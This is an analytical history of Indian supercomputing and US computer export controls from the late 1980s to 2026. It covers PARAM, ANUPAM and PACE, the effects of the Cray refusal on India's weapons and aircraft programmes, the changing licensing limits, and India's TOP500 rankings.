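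In a 1998 report in the journal Current Science, Basu criticised all the Indian efforts for poor scaling. Sinha and Nanjundiah answered that the Indian machines had scaled as well as an American forecasting model on a Cray C90 and the European model on a Fujitsu. Both had worked on the Flosolver version, so they were defending their own project. Their answer also didn't address how soon the forecast was ready, which mattered most to forecasters. A computer with slow processors can scale as well as a Cray and still deliver the forecast much later.

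Further work at NAL supported part of Basu's criticism. The team had not divided some calculations among the processors because they took little time on one. Under Amdahl's law, such calculations take up a larger share of the running time as processors are added, and NAL found that with more than four processors it had to divide these as well. *Scalability of the parallel GCM-T89 code*, whose title misprints the model's name, reports that a new hybrid method greatly improved the model's parallel efficiency and discusses points that earlier Indian versions had missed.

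NAL also changed the hardware by designing the Floswitch, a communication switch that adds the numbers from all the nodes and returns the total. Each node then sends its data once and receives the answer once, however many nodes there are. The switch adds the numbers in a fixed order, so the result is the same every time.

#### From tests to daily forecasts

The Indian parallel computer that eventually ran the daily forecast was BARC's ANUPAM, not a PARAM 8000 or 8600. In June 2005, Dhekne wrote in *High Performance Computing for Weather Prediction* that ANUPAM had replaced the weather centre's X-MP and had been producing forecasts there for five years. Dhekne headed BARC's computer division, but Nanjundiah, who did not work there, also says that the centre used BARC's machine for operational forecasting. NCMRWF's list of its computers omits ANUPAM and goes from the X-MP to a Cray SV1, bought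 in 2001. The centre probably used ANUPAM alongside the newer Crays.

ANUPAM's success shows that a parallel computer built in India could meet a forecaster's daily deadline, though eight years after the government had begun the tests. It does not show that Indian machines had caught up with Cray, because by about 2000 the X-MP had been running for 11 years and its design was nearly 20 years old. The weather centre gives the SV1's speed as 28.8 GFLOPS, more than a hundred times the X-MP's sustained speed, although the SV1 figure is probably a peak.

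Much of the delay came from the software. BARC's engineers first removed the instructions that worked only on a Cray and tested the program on ordinary computers from Sun, HP and Digital before dividing it among processors. They also had to move the model's supporting programs, which decoded observations from ships, balloons and satellites every half hour, rejected bad data, prepared the starting conditions and turned the output into maps. A daily service also needed spare equipment in case a node failed.

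Scientists at NAL and the Indian Institute of Science spent about three years rewriting the T80 model so that it no longer depended on one type of computer. The new version could run at several levels of detail instead of one, on anything from a parallel machine to a Windows PC, and teachers could use a coarse version in class. This work would have been useful even without an Indian supercomputer, because the weather centre no longer had to buy Crays to run its own program.

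Programs that suited parallel computers gave results much sooner. Around 1990, climate scientists at the Indian Institute of Science had a model of the monsoon but no computer powerful enough to run it in detail. The model used a grid instead of waves, so nodes communicated mostly with their neighbours. The scientists ran it on an early Flosolver to find out whether the bands of cloud that move north during the monsoon were real features of the model or a product of its coarse grid. The bands also appeared on a finer grid, and the scientists published their explanation of the movement in 1992. Flosolver was far slower than a Cray, but the team had no access to one.

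### Sales and exports

C-DAC sold about 30 machines of the PARAM 8000 and 8600 types, mostly in India. Different sources give these totals:

| Date | Total | Abroad | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | 14 buyers | at least five | Auerbach |
| October 1993 | 24 machines | four | Down To Earth |
| October 1996 | 30 machines | four | Martin and Raghuram |
| November 1996 | 32 machines | – | Business Standard |
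| 1998 | 35 machines made | – | Outlook India |

The largest known exports went to Russia. Down To Earth reported in 1993 that the Institute of Computer Aided Design had bought two 128-node machines. Each had a peak speed of 544 MFLOPS and, on Patnaik's figures, would have sustained perhaps 50 to 100. A Canadian university and a German university had also bought one PARAM each.

Auerbach's list of foreign buyers is longer than Down To Earth's, with universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. He may have counted the two Russian machines as two institutes, and the British order may have fallen through or still have been under discussion. Down To Earth's count of four exports is later and more specific, and Martin and Raghuram gave the same number three years afterwards.

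Indian buyers were mostly universities and government bodies. Patnaik names the Indian Institute of Science, which had been waiting for Cray No. 1205, and the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi. He warned that government funding might suffer unless parallel computers proved their commercial value, because most of their uses interested only academic and state institutions. C-DAC tried to widen the market through Kerala State Electronics Corporation, Indian Telephone Industries and Thermax. It trained their staff to build the hardware, which the companies would sell, but kept software sales for itself.

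Sales slowed after 1993. C-DAC had sold 24 machines in a little over two years but only eight more by November 1996, according to Business Standard's *C-Dac Develops Supercomputer*. Two of those eight were new PARAM 9000s, sold to the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research and the National Informatics Centre, the government's computing agency. C-DAC expected no more orders for the older models.

By then foreign competitors had faster machines and could sell them in India more easily. In Patnaik's comparison of 16-processor computers, the PARAM 9000 had a peak speed of 0.96 GFLOPS, an IBM machine 4.22 and a Silicon Graphics machine 5.76. He thought the Indian computers might still be cheaper for the same performance. Silicon Graphics, which had taken over Cray Research, also hired several of C-DAC's engineers.

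PARAM also had a software disadvantage. Martin and Raghuram wrote that nobody could buy a PARAM and start using it immediately, because users had to adapt their own programs. Bhasin likened a Cray to a product and a PARAM to a prototype. Even BARC, which had built ANUPAM, was planning to buy a Cray in 1996. H. K. Kaura, then head of its computer division, explained that BARC would have to modify its own machines for some of its fastest jobs.

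In a profile of Bhatkar, Outlook India nevertheless wrote that PARAM performed as well as a Cray at a fraction of the cost, and that Cray was cutting its prices to win Indian customers. The performance claim was roughly true of the 1991 PARAM and a one-processor Cray X-MP, but not of the Crays on sale when the profile appeared.

The sales probably did not repay the cost of developing PARAM. Thirty machines at $350,000 each would have brought in $10.5 million, less than half of the roughly $22 million C-DAC spent on its First Mission. The Russian machines presumably cost more than $350,000 each, and Indian customers may have paid less. Most buyers also depended on government money, so part of the income was money moving from one part of the Indian state to another.

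## Did the refusal slow India's nuclear and missile programmes?

The refusal probably had little effect on India's nuclear and missile programmes. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and flew its first intermediate-range missile in 1989, both before its weapons designers are known to have had a supercomputer. The clearest delay was to the design of a fighter aircraft. American controls may also have slowed work on smaller and more powerful warheads, but India has published too little about that work for outsiders to tell.

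### How much does a fast computer help?

Gary Milhollin, the law professor who campaigned against the sales, called the supercomputer the most powerful tool known for designing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. His main argument, in the Wisconsin Academy Review, was that designers could calculate whether a weapon would work instead of building one and setting it off. He cited an estimate by the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, that designing the high-explosive part of a weapon took about 180 physical tests in 1955 but, thanks to computers, fewer than five by 1990.

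Missile designers also save tests by calculating the heat and pressure on a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere, or how solid fuel burns inside a rocket. Milhollin noted that engineers had used the same technique on the hull of Stars and Stripes, the yacht that won back the America's Cup.

He conceded that a country could make its first atomic bomb without a supercomputer. One of his examples suggests that a slower machine would have been enough for a simple design. The Department of Energy had used a Cray to calculate the explosive power of the Manhattan Project's bomb, which nobody in the 1940s could determine without a test. The calculation took twenty minutes. In 1988 India already had a computer with a hundredth of the Cray's speed, which would have taken about 33 hours. Speed matters more for larger calculations, since a job that takes a Cray a week would take the slower computer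 nearly two years.

In June 1990, while Washington was considering the Bangalore sale, the computing consultant Jack Worlton published *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Manufacture of Nuclear Weapons*, a report whose title indicates that he thought others had exaggerated this role. Goodman and colleagues made a similar case in 1995. They wrote that a personal computer is enough for a basic nuclear weapon design, and that the common belief that such work required enormous computing power "is not and never was true". For second-generation weapons they put the minimum at about 1,500 MTOPS, but warned that even the fastest computer would probably not be enough without data from nuclear tests.

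The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Milhollin accepted that export controls could not prevent a first bomb, and Goodman and colleagues accepted that controls could slow a country's progress to better bombs. India had already exploded its first device, so the refusal could have worked only by delaying improved warheads and the missiles to carry them.

American departments still disagreed in 1998 about how much weapons programmes depended on computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, records that the Commerce Department did not consider computers a "choke point" for military production, while the Defense Department thought them important for developing weapons of mass destruction. When the auditors asked Commerce for evidence, it cited only the study by Goodman and colleagues, which the department had paid for. The Defense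 Department and other agencies had no information on how particular countries would use fast computers to develop missiles.

### The nuclear laboratory

The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Bombay developed India's nuclear devices. More than 2,000 of its scientists and engineers used its central computing facility. Patnaik writes that until 1992 they had only old Norsk Data computers, which took hours to solve problems of moderate size.

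During 1991 and 1992, BARC's computer staff discussed a faster machine with C-DAC. They estimated that BARC's existing problems required a sustained speed of 200 MFLOPS. BARC therefore wanted roughly the power of an X-MP/24, which would have sustained about 235 MFLOPS.

BARC decided to build its own parallel computer "in view of the vulnerability of this programme". Patnaik does not explain the phrase. BARC may have feared that a foreign supplier would cut it off, or it may not have wanted to depend on another Indian organisation.

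The result was ANUPAM, whose name means "unparalleled" in Sanskrit. BARC assembled the first version in 1992 from standard i860 circuit boards supplied by Wipro, an Indian company. ANUPAM began with eight nodes and grew to 16, 24 and then 32. Patnaik gives three measurements of its sustained speed:

| Program | Nodes | Sustained speed (MFLOPS) | Speed per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack, a large set of equations | 8 | 52 | 6.5 |
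| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 106 | 13.3 |
| Airflow through an aircraft's air intake | 24 | over 160 | 6.7 |

On Linpack, the eight-node machine reached only a quarter of the speed BARC wanted. At the same speed per node, 32 nodes would have reached 208 MFLOPS on Linpack and about 213 on the airflow program. The largest ANUPAM therefore probably just met BARC's requirement, provided the links between its nodes were fast enough.

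BARC had a machine of this size by the mid-1990s, when Patnaik was writing. If it could have bought an X-MP/24 in 1988 and used it freely, it would have had the same power perhaps five years earlier. But the United States never offered it such a computer. The Cray under discussion was for weather forecasting, and the safeguards on the model that India bought barred nuclear research. The choice between one processor and two therefore made no difference to BARC, which was affected instead by the broader American policy of keeping fast computers away from Indian nuclear laboratories.

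Patnaik writes that BARC's scientists and outside users had more than 50 programs running on ANUPAM. The ones he describes deal with protein structure, the electrons in materials and airflow, and none is a weapons program. This is only weak evidence that BARC kept weapons work off the machine, since a nuclear laboratory would be unlikely to list such work in an international survey of computing.

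The United States had no means of checking whether BARC used ANUPAM for weapons. The weather centre's Cray came with foreign safeguards, but BARC had built ANUPAM itself and did not have to report its use to any supplier. The same was true of PARAM. In 1998 American energy officials believed that the latest PARAM could perform at about 2,000 MTOPS, but GAO reports that they were refused access to test it.

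### The combat aircraft

The refusal had a clearer effect on the Light Combat Aircraft. Its designers at the Aeronautical Development Agency already needed a supercomputer in March 1987, when the defence ministry's scientific adviser proposed what became PACE as a substitute for the Cray. The agency's aerodynamicists advised PACE's builders throughout the project.

The 128-node PACE was ready in 1992. Venkataraman blamed the usual technical problems, power cuts and two long curfews for slowing the work. The machine did what its builders expected, but Patnaik reports that it sustained only a little over 30 MFLOPS on large problems, about a quarter of the speed of the Cray in Delhi. By then the designers wanted much more speed. According to reports from the same year, the weather centre had turned away engineers with urgent aircraft and missile calculations.

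PACE+, the faster successor, was working by 1995 or 1996. Venkataraman wrote in 1996 that it was running round the clock at the agency, with a speed approaching 1 GFLOPS, by which he probably meant its peak speed. The aircraft's designers therefore waited eight or nine years for a computer at least as fast as a Cray X-MP.

The wait probably slowed India's aircraft designers more than it limited what they could design. Goodman and colleagues asked American aircraft designers what the slowest adequate computer would have been for their work. For the F-117A, an early stealth aircraft, Lockheed's specialists named a VAX-11/780, a late-1970s minicomputer rated at 0.8 MTOPS. The much more demanding F-22 fighter did require high-performance computing, and its designers used a two-processor Cray Y-MP rated at 958 MTOPS. The Indian aircraft was not a stealth design, so it probably required much less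 computing power than the F-22.

Slow runs still hinder design, because an engineer who waits a week for each result instead of a night tries fewer wing shapes or takes longer to finish. Venkataraman does not estimate how many months this delayed the aircraft.

### American computers in Bangalore

India withdrew its application for Cray No. 1205 in December 1992. In 1994, IBM installed a computer at the same institution, the Indian Institute of Science, under an American export licence. According to Milhollin's June 1998 article in The Washington Post, it ran at 1.4 billion operations per second. That was more than six times the Cray's peak of about 214 million. The institute got the IBM computer four years after its first known application for a Cray.

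IBM raised the computer's speed to 3.2 billion operations per second in March 1997 and to 5.8 billion that June, both times without a licence. Milhollin called this an apparent violation of the law, and the US Customs Service opened an investigation. Digital Equipment Corporation had also shipped the institute a supercomputer under licence in 1996.

Milhollin considered the institute a missile research site. It appeared on a British government list of organisations that bought goods for India's missile programmes, and he wrote that it developed rocket propellants, guidance systems and nose cones. He predicted that the DEC computer "will come in handy" there. IBM's spokesman said the company had no indication that anyone had used its machine for anything but university research. IBM was under investigation, which gave it a strong reason to say this, but Milhollin gave no example of a missile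 calculation on either computer.

Even if the institute used the computers for missile work, the refusal of No. 1205 had held it back for only a few years. American licensing officials ended the delay themselves, before any PARAM had matched the IBM's speed on real programs.

### The missiles

India's main ballistic missiles of the period were the Prithvi, with a range of about 150 miles, and the Agni, with a range of about 1,500. The Prithvi first flew in 1988 and the Agni in 1989. C-DAC did not finish the PARAM 8000 until 1991. India inaugurated the weather centre's Cray two months before the Agni's flight, but missile designers were not allowed to use it. The flights show that India could build and launch both missiles without a supercomputer. They are weak evidence about the missiles' accuracy or weight, which better calculations might have improved.

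Milhollin's account of the Agni suggests why its designers could manage without a Cray. He wrote in The Washington Post that its first stage was identical to that of the Scout, an American space rocket for which the United States had supplied design data. The second-stage motor came from a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, and Germany's space agency had helped with the guidance system. Engineers who start from proven parts have fewer calculations to make than those who design everything themselves. If Milhollin was right about these origins, American rocket data and German advice helped the Agni more than a Cray could have.

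| Year | Computers | Missiles and nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A few mainframes | First nuclear explosion |
| 1988 | Mainframes and minicomputers below 10 MFLOPS | First Prithvi flight |
| 1989 | Weather Cray in service, closed to weapons designers | First Agni flight |
| 1992 | First ANUPAM; 128-node PACE | Second Agni flight |
| 1994 | IBM computer at the Indian Institute of Science | Third Agni flight |
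| 1996 | PACE+ in use; DEC computer shipped to the institute | – |
| 1997 | IBM computer upgraded twice | – |
| 1998 | PARAM estimated at 2,000 MTOPS | Five nuclear explosions in May |

### The tests of May 1998

India exploded five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and said that one was a hydrogen bomb. Outside seismologists doubted that this device had worked fully. The CIA's director had warned Congress in May 1989 that India appeared to be working on a hydrogen bomb, and Milhollin, writing in the Wisconsin Academy Review, cited the warning as a reason to refuse the sales.

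India's nuclear tests in 1998 showed that American computer controls had not stopped it from building nuclear weapons. Almost nobody had expected the controls to do that, so the tests do not prove that the refusal failed. By then India had several computers above or close to the 1,500 MTOPS that Goodman and colleagues considered necessary for second-generation designs. This does not show that BARC used them, since its designers may have finished their work years earlier on slower machines.

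The date of the tests does not show how long the design took, either, because a government can store a finished device until it decides to explode it. Milhollin himself attributed the tests to a shaky government's wish for support at home. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, argued that nontechnical factors may matter most to a nuclear programme's chances of success, such as a government's ability to manage long and complex projects, its foreign business contacts and its supply of hard currency. India had managed its programme through more than two decades of foreign restrictions.

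Johnston quotes Senator John Glenn's 1989 warning that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal by a "more insidious route", computer simulation, without ever exploding a device. India instead tested openly, which suggests that it either did not trust simulation alone or wanted the world to see what it could do.

The tests also made India's computers more useful, because until 1998 India had data from only one nuclear explosion for its simulations. In June 1998, a month after the tests, the US Department of Energy finished a study which, according to GAO's summary, found that India and Pakistan might now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes. The department estimated that PARAM was in that range, and the IBM machine at the Indian Institute of Science was already faster. If a lack of fast computers ever seriously limited Indian warhead design, it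 was probably after 1998, when the X-MP was long obsolete.

Specialists could not say how much such computers would help even China, which had far more nuclear test data than India. The House Select Committee that investigated Chinese espionage thought computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might let China use stolen American warhead designs without further tests, but called the computers' precise utility unclear.

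A firmer answer would require records that India keeps secret, including when BARC settled the 1998 designs, which computers its weapons designers used, and which calculations they put off or simplified because those computers were too slow. BARC may also have had machines that no public survey listed. The strongest available evidence that the refusal harmed an Indian military programme comes from the combat aircraft, whose designers asked for a Cray and had to wait for PACE.

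## What became of the export controls and of Indian supercomputing after 1991?

The United States never abolished its controls on computer exports to India, but it repeatedly raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence. By March 2002 an American company needed no licence to sell an Indian civilian buyer a machine faster than any PARAM then in existence. C-DAC went on building PARAMs, mostly with American processors. In November 2026 India's fastest listed computer was a private company's AI cluster, about one twenty-sixth as fast as the world's fastest.

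### The foreign-availability argument

An export control achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere. American officials called this problem foreign availability, and in the 1990s the computer industry used it to argue for looser rules. If India could build a PARAM, blocking the sale of a Cray cost an American company revenue without keeping fast computers out of India.

Goodman and colleagues examined the argument in a 1995 study. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, it recommended limits that reflected both the needs of important military applications and the government's inability to control some technologies. A limit can't be enforced if it is below the speed that buyers can get anyway, and it offers no protection if it is above the speed that a weapons designer needs. The speed available to buyers rises every year as ordinary computers improve, while the speed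 needed for any given weapon stays about the same. Once the available speed exceeds the needed speed, no limit can protect that application.

The study estimated that developing improved nuclear weapons required about 1,500 MTOPS, a threshold India had probably passed by 1996. That year the United States began letting Indian civilian buyers purchase computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence.

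PARAM was weaker evidence for foreign availability than it seemed. The PARAM 8000 was probably slower than the X-MP/24 on real programs, and from 1992 an American chip did most of PARAM's arithmetic. The United States could in theory have held PARAM back by controlling that chip, but the chip was already on general sale. In 1999 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board described a similar problem, which was that buyers could link ordinary computers, each below the limit, into one machine above it.

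Critics thought the government relied too much on commercial availability when setting export limits. GAO found that the Clinton administration had raised the limits to match what was on sale without assessing what military work the faster machines would make possible. American law also did not define "widely available". In a 2001 Senate debate, Jon Kyl argued that the United States should not arm countries that threatened its security, and that fighting proliferation required some self-discipline at home.

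### Cray returns to India

In January 1996 the US Commerce Department began sorting countries into four tiers for computer exports. It put India in Tier 3 with Pakistan, China and Russia, all countries where it saw a risk that computers would end up in weapons programmes. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to military and weapons users in these countries, and computers above 7,000 MTOPS to anyone else there.

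The two limits help explain the dispute over IBM's unlicensed upgrades at the Indian Institute of Science in 1997. The upgrades were probably legal if the institute was an ordinary university, but not if it was a missile research site, as Milhollin considered it.

Silicon Graphics, Cray's new owner, was offering Cray machines for sale in India by October 1996, four years after the sale of No. 1205 lapsed. Pradeep Marwaha, its business development manager, told Martin and Raghuram that the company saw a potential market there and that the US government had relaxed its embargoes. The largest Cray J90 had a peak speed of 6.4 GFLOPS, so most civilian buyers probably needed no licence for one.

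Bhatkar, C-DAC's director, was unhappy about the competition. He said the Americans' interest was no longer only commercial and that they wanted to stop India from developing a supercomputer industry. He also asked why India should open its market when, in his account, Europe used its own machines and the United States kept Japanese ones out. C-DAC had PARAMs to sell, and Silicon Graphics had an ordinary commercial reason to be in India.

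C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that if BARC and NAL bought Crays, they would neglect their own computers, and the United States might then refuse to sell them the next generation. The United States tightened its policy again less than two years later.

### The rules of February 1998

The 1996 rules relied on exporters to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones, which soon caused problems. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong reportedly sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules.

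Congress responded with a law that covered civilian buyers too. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to any Tier 3 country. The departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. American officials also had to check every such machine after delivery. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the law as partly a response to the Cox Committee's report on China, but that cannot be right, because the law passed before the House created the committee in 1998 and published its report in 1999.

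The rules took effect on 3 February 1998 and covered 50 countries, Ahmed and Mazumdar reported that week. The Indian market for high-end American systems was worth about Rs 2.5 billion. The three main manufacturers had more than 500 installations in the country, including workstations, servers and Crays. An IBM representative said the rules would affect about 30 per cent of the company's Indian sales. Many of the servers above 2,000 MTOPS ran databases or served internet providers, so rules meant for supercomputers also covered business equipment.

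The new rules also affected the meteorologists, who were planning to spend about Rs 500 million on a new Cray to replace the old one. The weather centre's next Cray came only in 2001. The rules may have contributed to the delay, although budgets could also explain it.

The newspaper expected C-DAC to benefit. The centre had sold five of its current 2-GFLOPS machines, and a customer could buy one without involving the American government.

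### PARAM 10000

C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000 on 28 March 1998. It had a peak speed of 100 GFLOPS, about 90 times that of the PARAM 8000. According to Frontline's *Towards teraflops* (1998), C-DAC had decided in 1993, at the start of its second mission, to use standard chips wherever possible. The new machine had 48 nodes with UltraSPARC-II processors from Sun, an American company.

Each processor ran at 300 million cycles a second and could finish two floating-point operations per cycle, for a peak of 600 MFLOPS. A single chip had more than half the peak speed of the entire 256-node machine of 1991. Forty-eight processors would have reached only 29 GFLOPS, so most nodes must have held three or four. The PARAM 10000 sustained 38 GFLOPS on Linpack, the equation-solving test.

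The PARAM 10000's peak speed also casts doubt on a 1998 estimate by American energy officials, who put the latest PARAM at about 2,000 MTOPS. That figure fits the 2-GFLOPS model but is about 50 times too low for the PARAM 10000.

Frontline called the new machine Asia's second largest supercomputer. *Giga-hit or mega-flop?*, a 1998 Down To Earth article that the magazine's website dates to 2015, called it Asia's second fastest. The speed claim was wrong because two Japanese machines, CP-PACS and the Numerical Wind Tunnel, had already sustained well over 200 GFLOPS on Linpack. India may have been the second Asian country to build a computer of this class.

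Down To Earth was otherwise sceptical. It pointed out that American computers were ten times as fast and that C-DAC had to tailor the software for every installation. The price of Rs 500 million was low, but the buyer also had to pay for software development. J. Srihari Raju, an industry analyst, told Frontline that desktop computers were taking over much of the work once reserved for special machines. He said PARAM's appeal was "just patriotism" unless it could compete for the rest.

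### Sanctions, then easing

India's nuclear tests in May 1998 triggered mandatory sanctions under American law. In November the Commerce Department added many Indian nuclear, missile and space organisations to its Entity List, which meant that American companies needed a licence to sell them even ordinary computers. In September 2001 President George W. Bush waived the 1998 sanctions, though some Indian organisations stayed on the list longer.

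The general speed limit rose throughout this period. The table gives the limits for civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries, as McLoughlin and Fergusson report them.

| Announced | Speed above which a civilian buyer needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

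The export limit rose 27-fold in six years, and the separate, lower limit for military users ended in 2000. The PARAM 10000, at roughly 100,000 MTOPS, was well below the 2002 limit.

The government raised the limit the last time because ordinary chips had become faster. Intel's new Itanium chip rated 6,500 MTOPS by itself, and a common server with 32 of them rated about 190,000. The government set the new limit high enough that companies could still sell that server without a licence. By 2004 a new desktop computer rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the speed that had required advance notice in 1998.

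President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the controls on fast computers because no meaningful standard remained for them. The law Congress had passed for 1998 still required the controls, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. By then the controls had little effect on what an Indian university or weather service could buy.

The weather centre, which had waited years for a Cray with one processor, bought computers from IBM in 2009 and 2013, Cray in 2018 and the French manufacturer Bull in 2024, according to TOP500, a ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers on the Linpack benchmark. The 2024 machine, Arunika, reached 5.94 PFLOPS (5.94 million GFLOPS). It is roughly 50 million times as fast as the X-MP/14, though the X-MP's speed was measured on a weather model and Arunika's on Linpack.

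### PARAM Padma and EKA

C-DAC delivered its next machine, PARAM Padma, in December 2002. It consisted of IBM servers joined by PARAMNet, a network that C-DAC designed. In June 2003 it ranked 169th in the world at 532 GFLOPS, according to TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)*.

Another Indian machine on the same list as Padma was slightly faster, at 626 GFLOPS, although Indian accounts often call Padma the first Indian computer to appear there. The other machine had 574 processors to Padma's 248 but reached only 23 per cent of its peak speed, while Padma reached 54 per cent. PARAMNet probably helped Padma, because a slow network leaves processors waiting. Padma's IBM processors may also have been better suited to the test.

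C-DAC enlarged Padma to 280 processors within months, yet by November 2003 it had fallen to 258th.

The privately funded EKA (Sanskrit for "one") achieved the highest ranking of any Indian supercomputer to date when it placed fourth on the TOP500 list in November 2007, at 0.118 PFLOPS. Computational Research Laboratories, a Tata-owned company in Pune, had assembled it from Hewlett-Packard servers with Intel processors. EKA provided about 60 per cent of the combined speed of the nine Indian systems on that list. C-DAC's PARAM Yuva, also built with Hewlett-Packard servers and Intel processors, ranked 69th a year later.

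### The National Supercomputing Mission

In April 2015 the government launched the National Supercomputing Mission, with a budget of Rs 45 billion (about $730 million at the time). C-DAC and the Indian Institute of Science run it. The First Mission had aimed to build one fast computer, but the new mission was meant to install 73 machines at universities and laboratories around the country by 2022.

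The mission is well behind that schedule. By 21 November 2024 it had installed 33 machines with a combined 32 PFLOPS, according to a minister quoted in Rediff's *India Deploys 33 Supercomputers*. By September 2026 it had 40 machines with 68 PFLOPS, according to IANS's *India’s supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). It added 36 PFLOPS in less than two years, more than it had installed in all the years before.

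Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated another machine, Param Pragya, on 8 August 2026 at the Sonipat campus of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. ANI's *PM Modi Inaugurates AI Supercomputer Param Pragya at IIT Delhi, Honors Students* (2026) describes it as a facility for AI, data science and other research but does not state its speed.

The mission's combined capacity of 68 PFLOPS is useful to researchers who previously had nothing comparable, but no single user has all of it available. Shakti Cloud, a commercial computer in Mumbai owned by the data-centre company Yotta, has a peak speed of 103 PFLOPS, which is higher than that of all 40 of the mission's machines together.

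### India's places on the TOP500 list

Yotta's Shakti Cloud entered the TOP500 list at 28th in November 2025, according to TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited*. Some accounts give India's best place that month as 188th, the rank of AIRAWAT, an AI computer at C-DAC. When its first 4,000 or so NVIDIA H100 chips arrived in March 2024, Yotta (2024) had said they would power the world's tenth fastest supercomputer.

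These were the leading Indian systems in 2026. The ranks are for November except where the table gives June.

| System | Owner | Linpack speed (PFLOPS) | Rank | Server maker | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakti Cloud | Yotta | 84.3 | 35 | Dell (US) | Intel, NVIDIA |
| AIRAWAT | C-DAC | 8.5 | 211 (June) | Netweb (India) | AMD, NVIDIA |
| Arka | Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology | 8.3 | 234 | Bull (France) | AMD |
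| PARAM Rudra-104 | C-DAC | 7.0 | 245 (June) | C-DAC | Intel, NVIDIA |
| Arunika | NCMRWF | 5.9 | 293 | Bull (France) | AMD |
| PARAM Rudra-103 | C-DAC | 4.5 | 341 | C-DAC | Intel |

A supercomputer's rank falls quickly if its owner does not upgrade it. AIRAWAT ranked 75th in June 2023 and dropped 136 places in three years while running at the same speed. PARAM Siddhi-AI ranked 62nd in November 2020 (63rd in press reports). According to C-DAC's page, only one of its machines was still on the list by November 2024, evidently the faster AIRAWAT.

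The Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology in Pune has followed the same pattern. Its IBM computer ranked 37th on the TOP500 list in June 2013, but by June 2017 the institute's best place was 262nd. In January 2018 it commissioned Pratyush, a Cray used for weather and monsoon forecasts, and the machine ranked 39th that June. Business Standard reported that India had reached the top 50 for the first time, but EKA had done so in 2007 and the institute's own IBM computer in 2013. Pratyush's successor, Arka, entered the list at 188th in November 2024. The institute then enlarged it from 5.9 to 8.3 PFLOPS, but two years after its debut it had fallen to 234th, according to TOP500's *Arka*.

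### Did the gap narrow?

India's distance from the leader has varied widely since 1998, with no steady improvement.

| Date | India's fastest | World's fastest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1998 | PARAM 10000, 38 GFLOPS | ASCI Red (US), 1,338 GFLOPS | 35 |
| June 2003 | 574-processor machine, 626 GFLOPS | Earth Simulator (Japan), 35,860 GFLOPS | 57 |
| November 2007 | EKA, 0.118 PFLOPS | BlueGene/L (US), 0.478 PFLOPS | 4 |
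| June 2018 | Pratyush, 3.76 PFLOPS | Summit (US), 122 PFLOPS | 32 |
| November 2020 | PARAM Siddhi-AI, 4.62 PFLOPS | Fugaku (Japan), 442 PFLOPS | 96 |
| November 2026 | Shakti Cloud, 84.3 PFLOPS | LineShine (China), 2,198 PFLOPS | 26 |

The two smallest ratios come from machines that companies bought. Without Shakti Cloud, India's best system in 2026 would be AIRAWAT, and the ratio would be 259, far worse than when C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000. AIRAWAT still gives Indian researchers a machine more than 200,000 times as fast as the PARAM 10000, but the fastest foreign machines improved even more.

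The ratios depend on Linpack, a test that most large computers run faster than they run real programs. A second test, HPCG, moves more data and is closer to a weather or fluid calculation. LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, at 22 PFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is 1 per cent of its Linpack speed.

The list has also become a poorer guide to a country's computing power. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres, which are taking up much of the new hardware. Many of their owners never submit a result. The owner of Shakti Cloud, an Indian AI cluster, did submit one, so the table compares that cluster with a foreign scientific machine and leaves out the largest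 AI clusters abroad.

### Indian servers, foreign processors

Every leading Indian system in 2026 used processors designed by American companies. C-DAC's main hardware contribution to its two Rudra machines was the server, meaning the box and circuit boards that hold the processors and memory. The division of labour was similar in the PARAM 8000.

The Indian share of the technology has shrunk in some respects. C-DAC designed the PARAM 8000's network hardware and system software, and Padma still used C-DAC's PARAMNet. TOP500 lists PARAM Rudra-103 with an InfiniBand network, which is an international standard, and the free operating system Rocky Linux. Its compiler, mathematical library and message-passing software come from Intel. These choices made sense because scientists can run standard programs on such a machine without the rewriting that put customers off in the 1990s.

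Official descriptions can hide how much is imported. In November 2024 a minister said that India had designed, developed and manufactured the first three PARAM Rudra supercomputers entirely domestically. TOP500 credits C-DAC with the servers of the two later Rudra machines but lists Intel processors in both and NVIDIA chips in the faster one. PARAM Siddhi-AI followed an NVIDIA design even more closely. C-DAC added its own software to a standard NVIDIA layout, according to domain-b's *India’s Param Siddhi-AI is 63rd among world’s top 500 supercomputers*.

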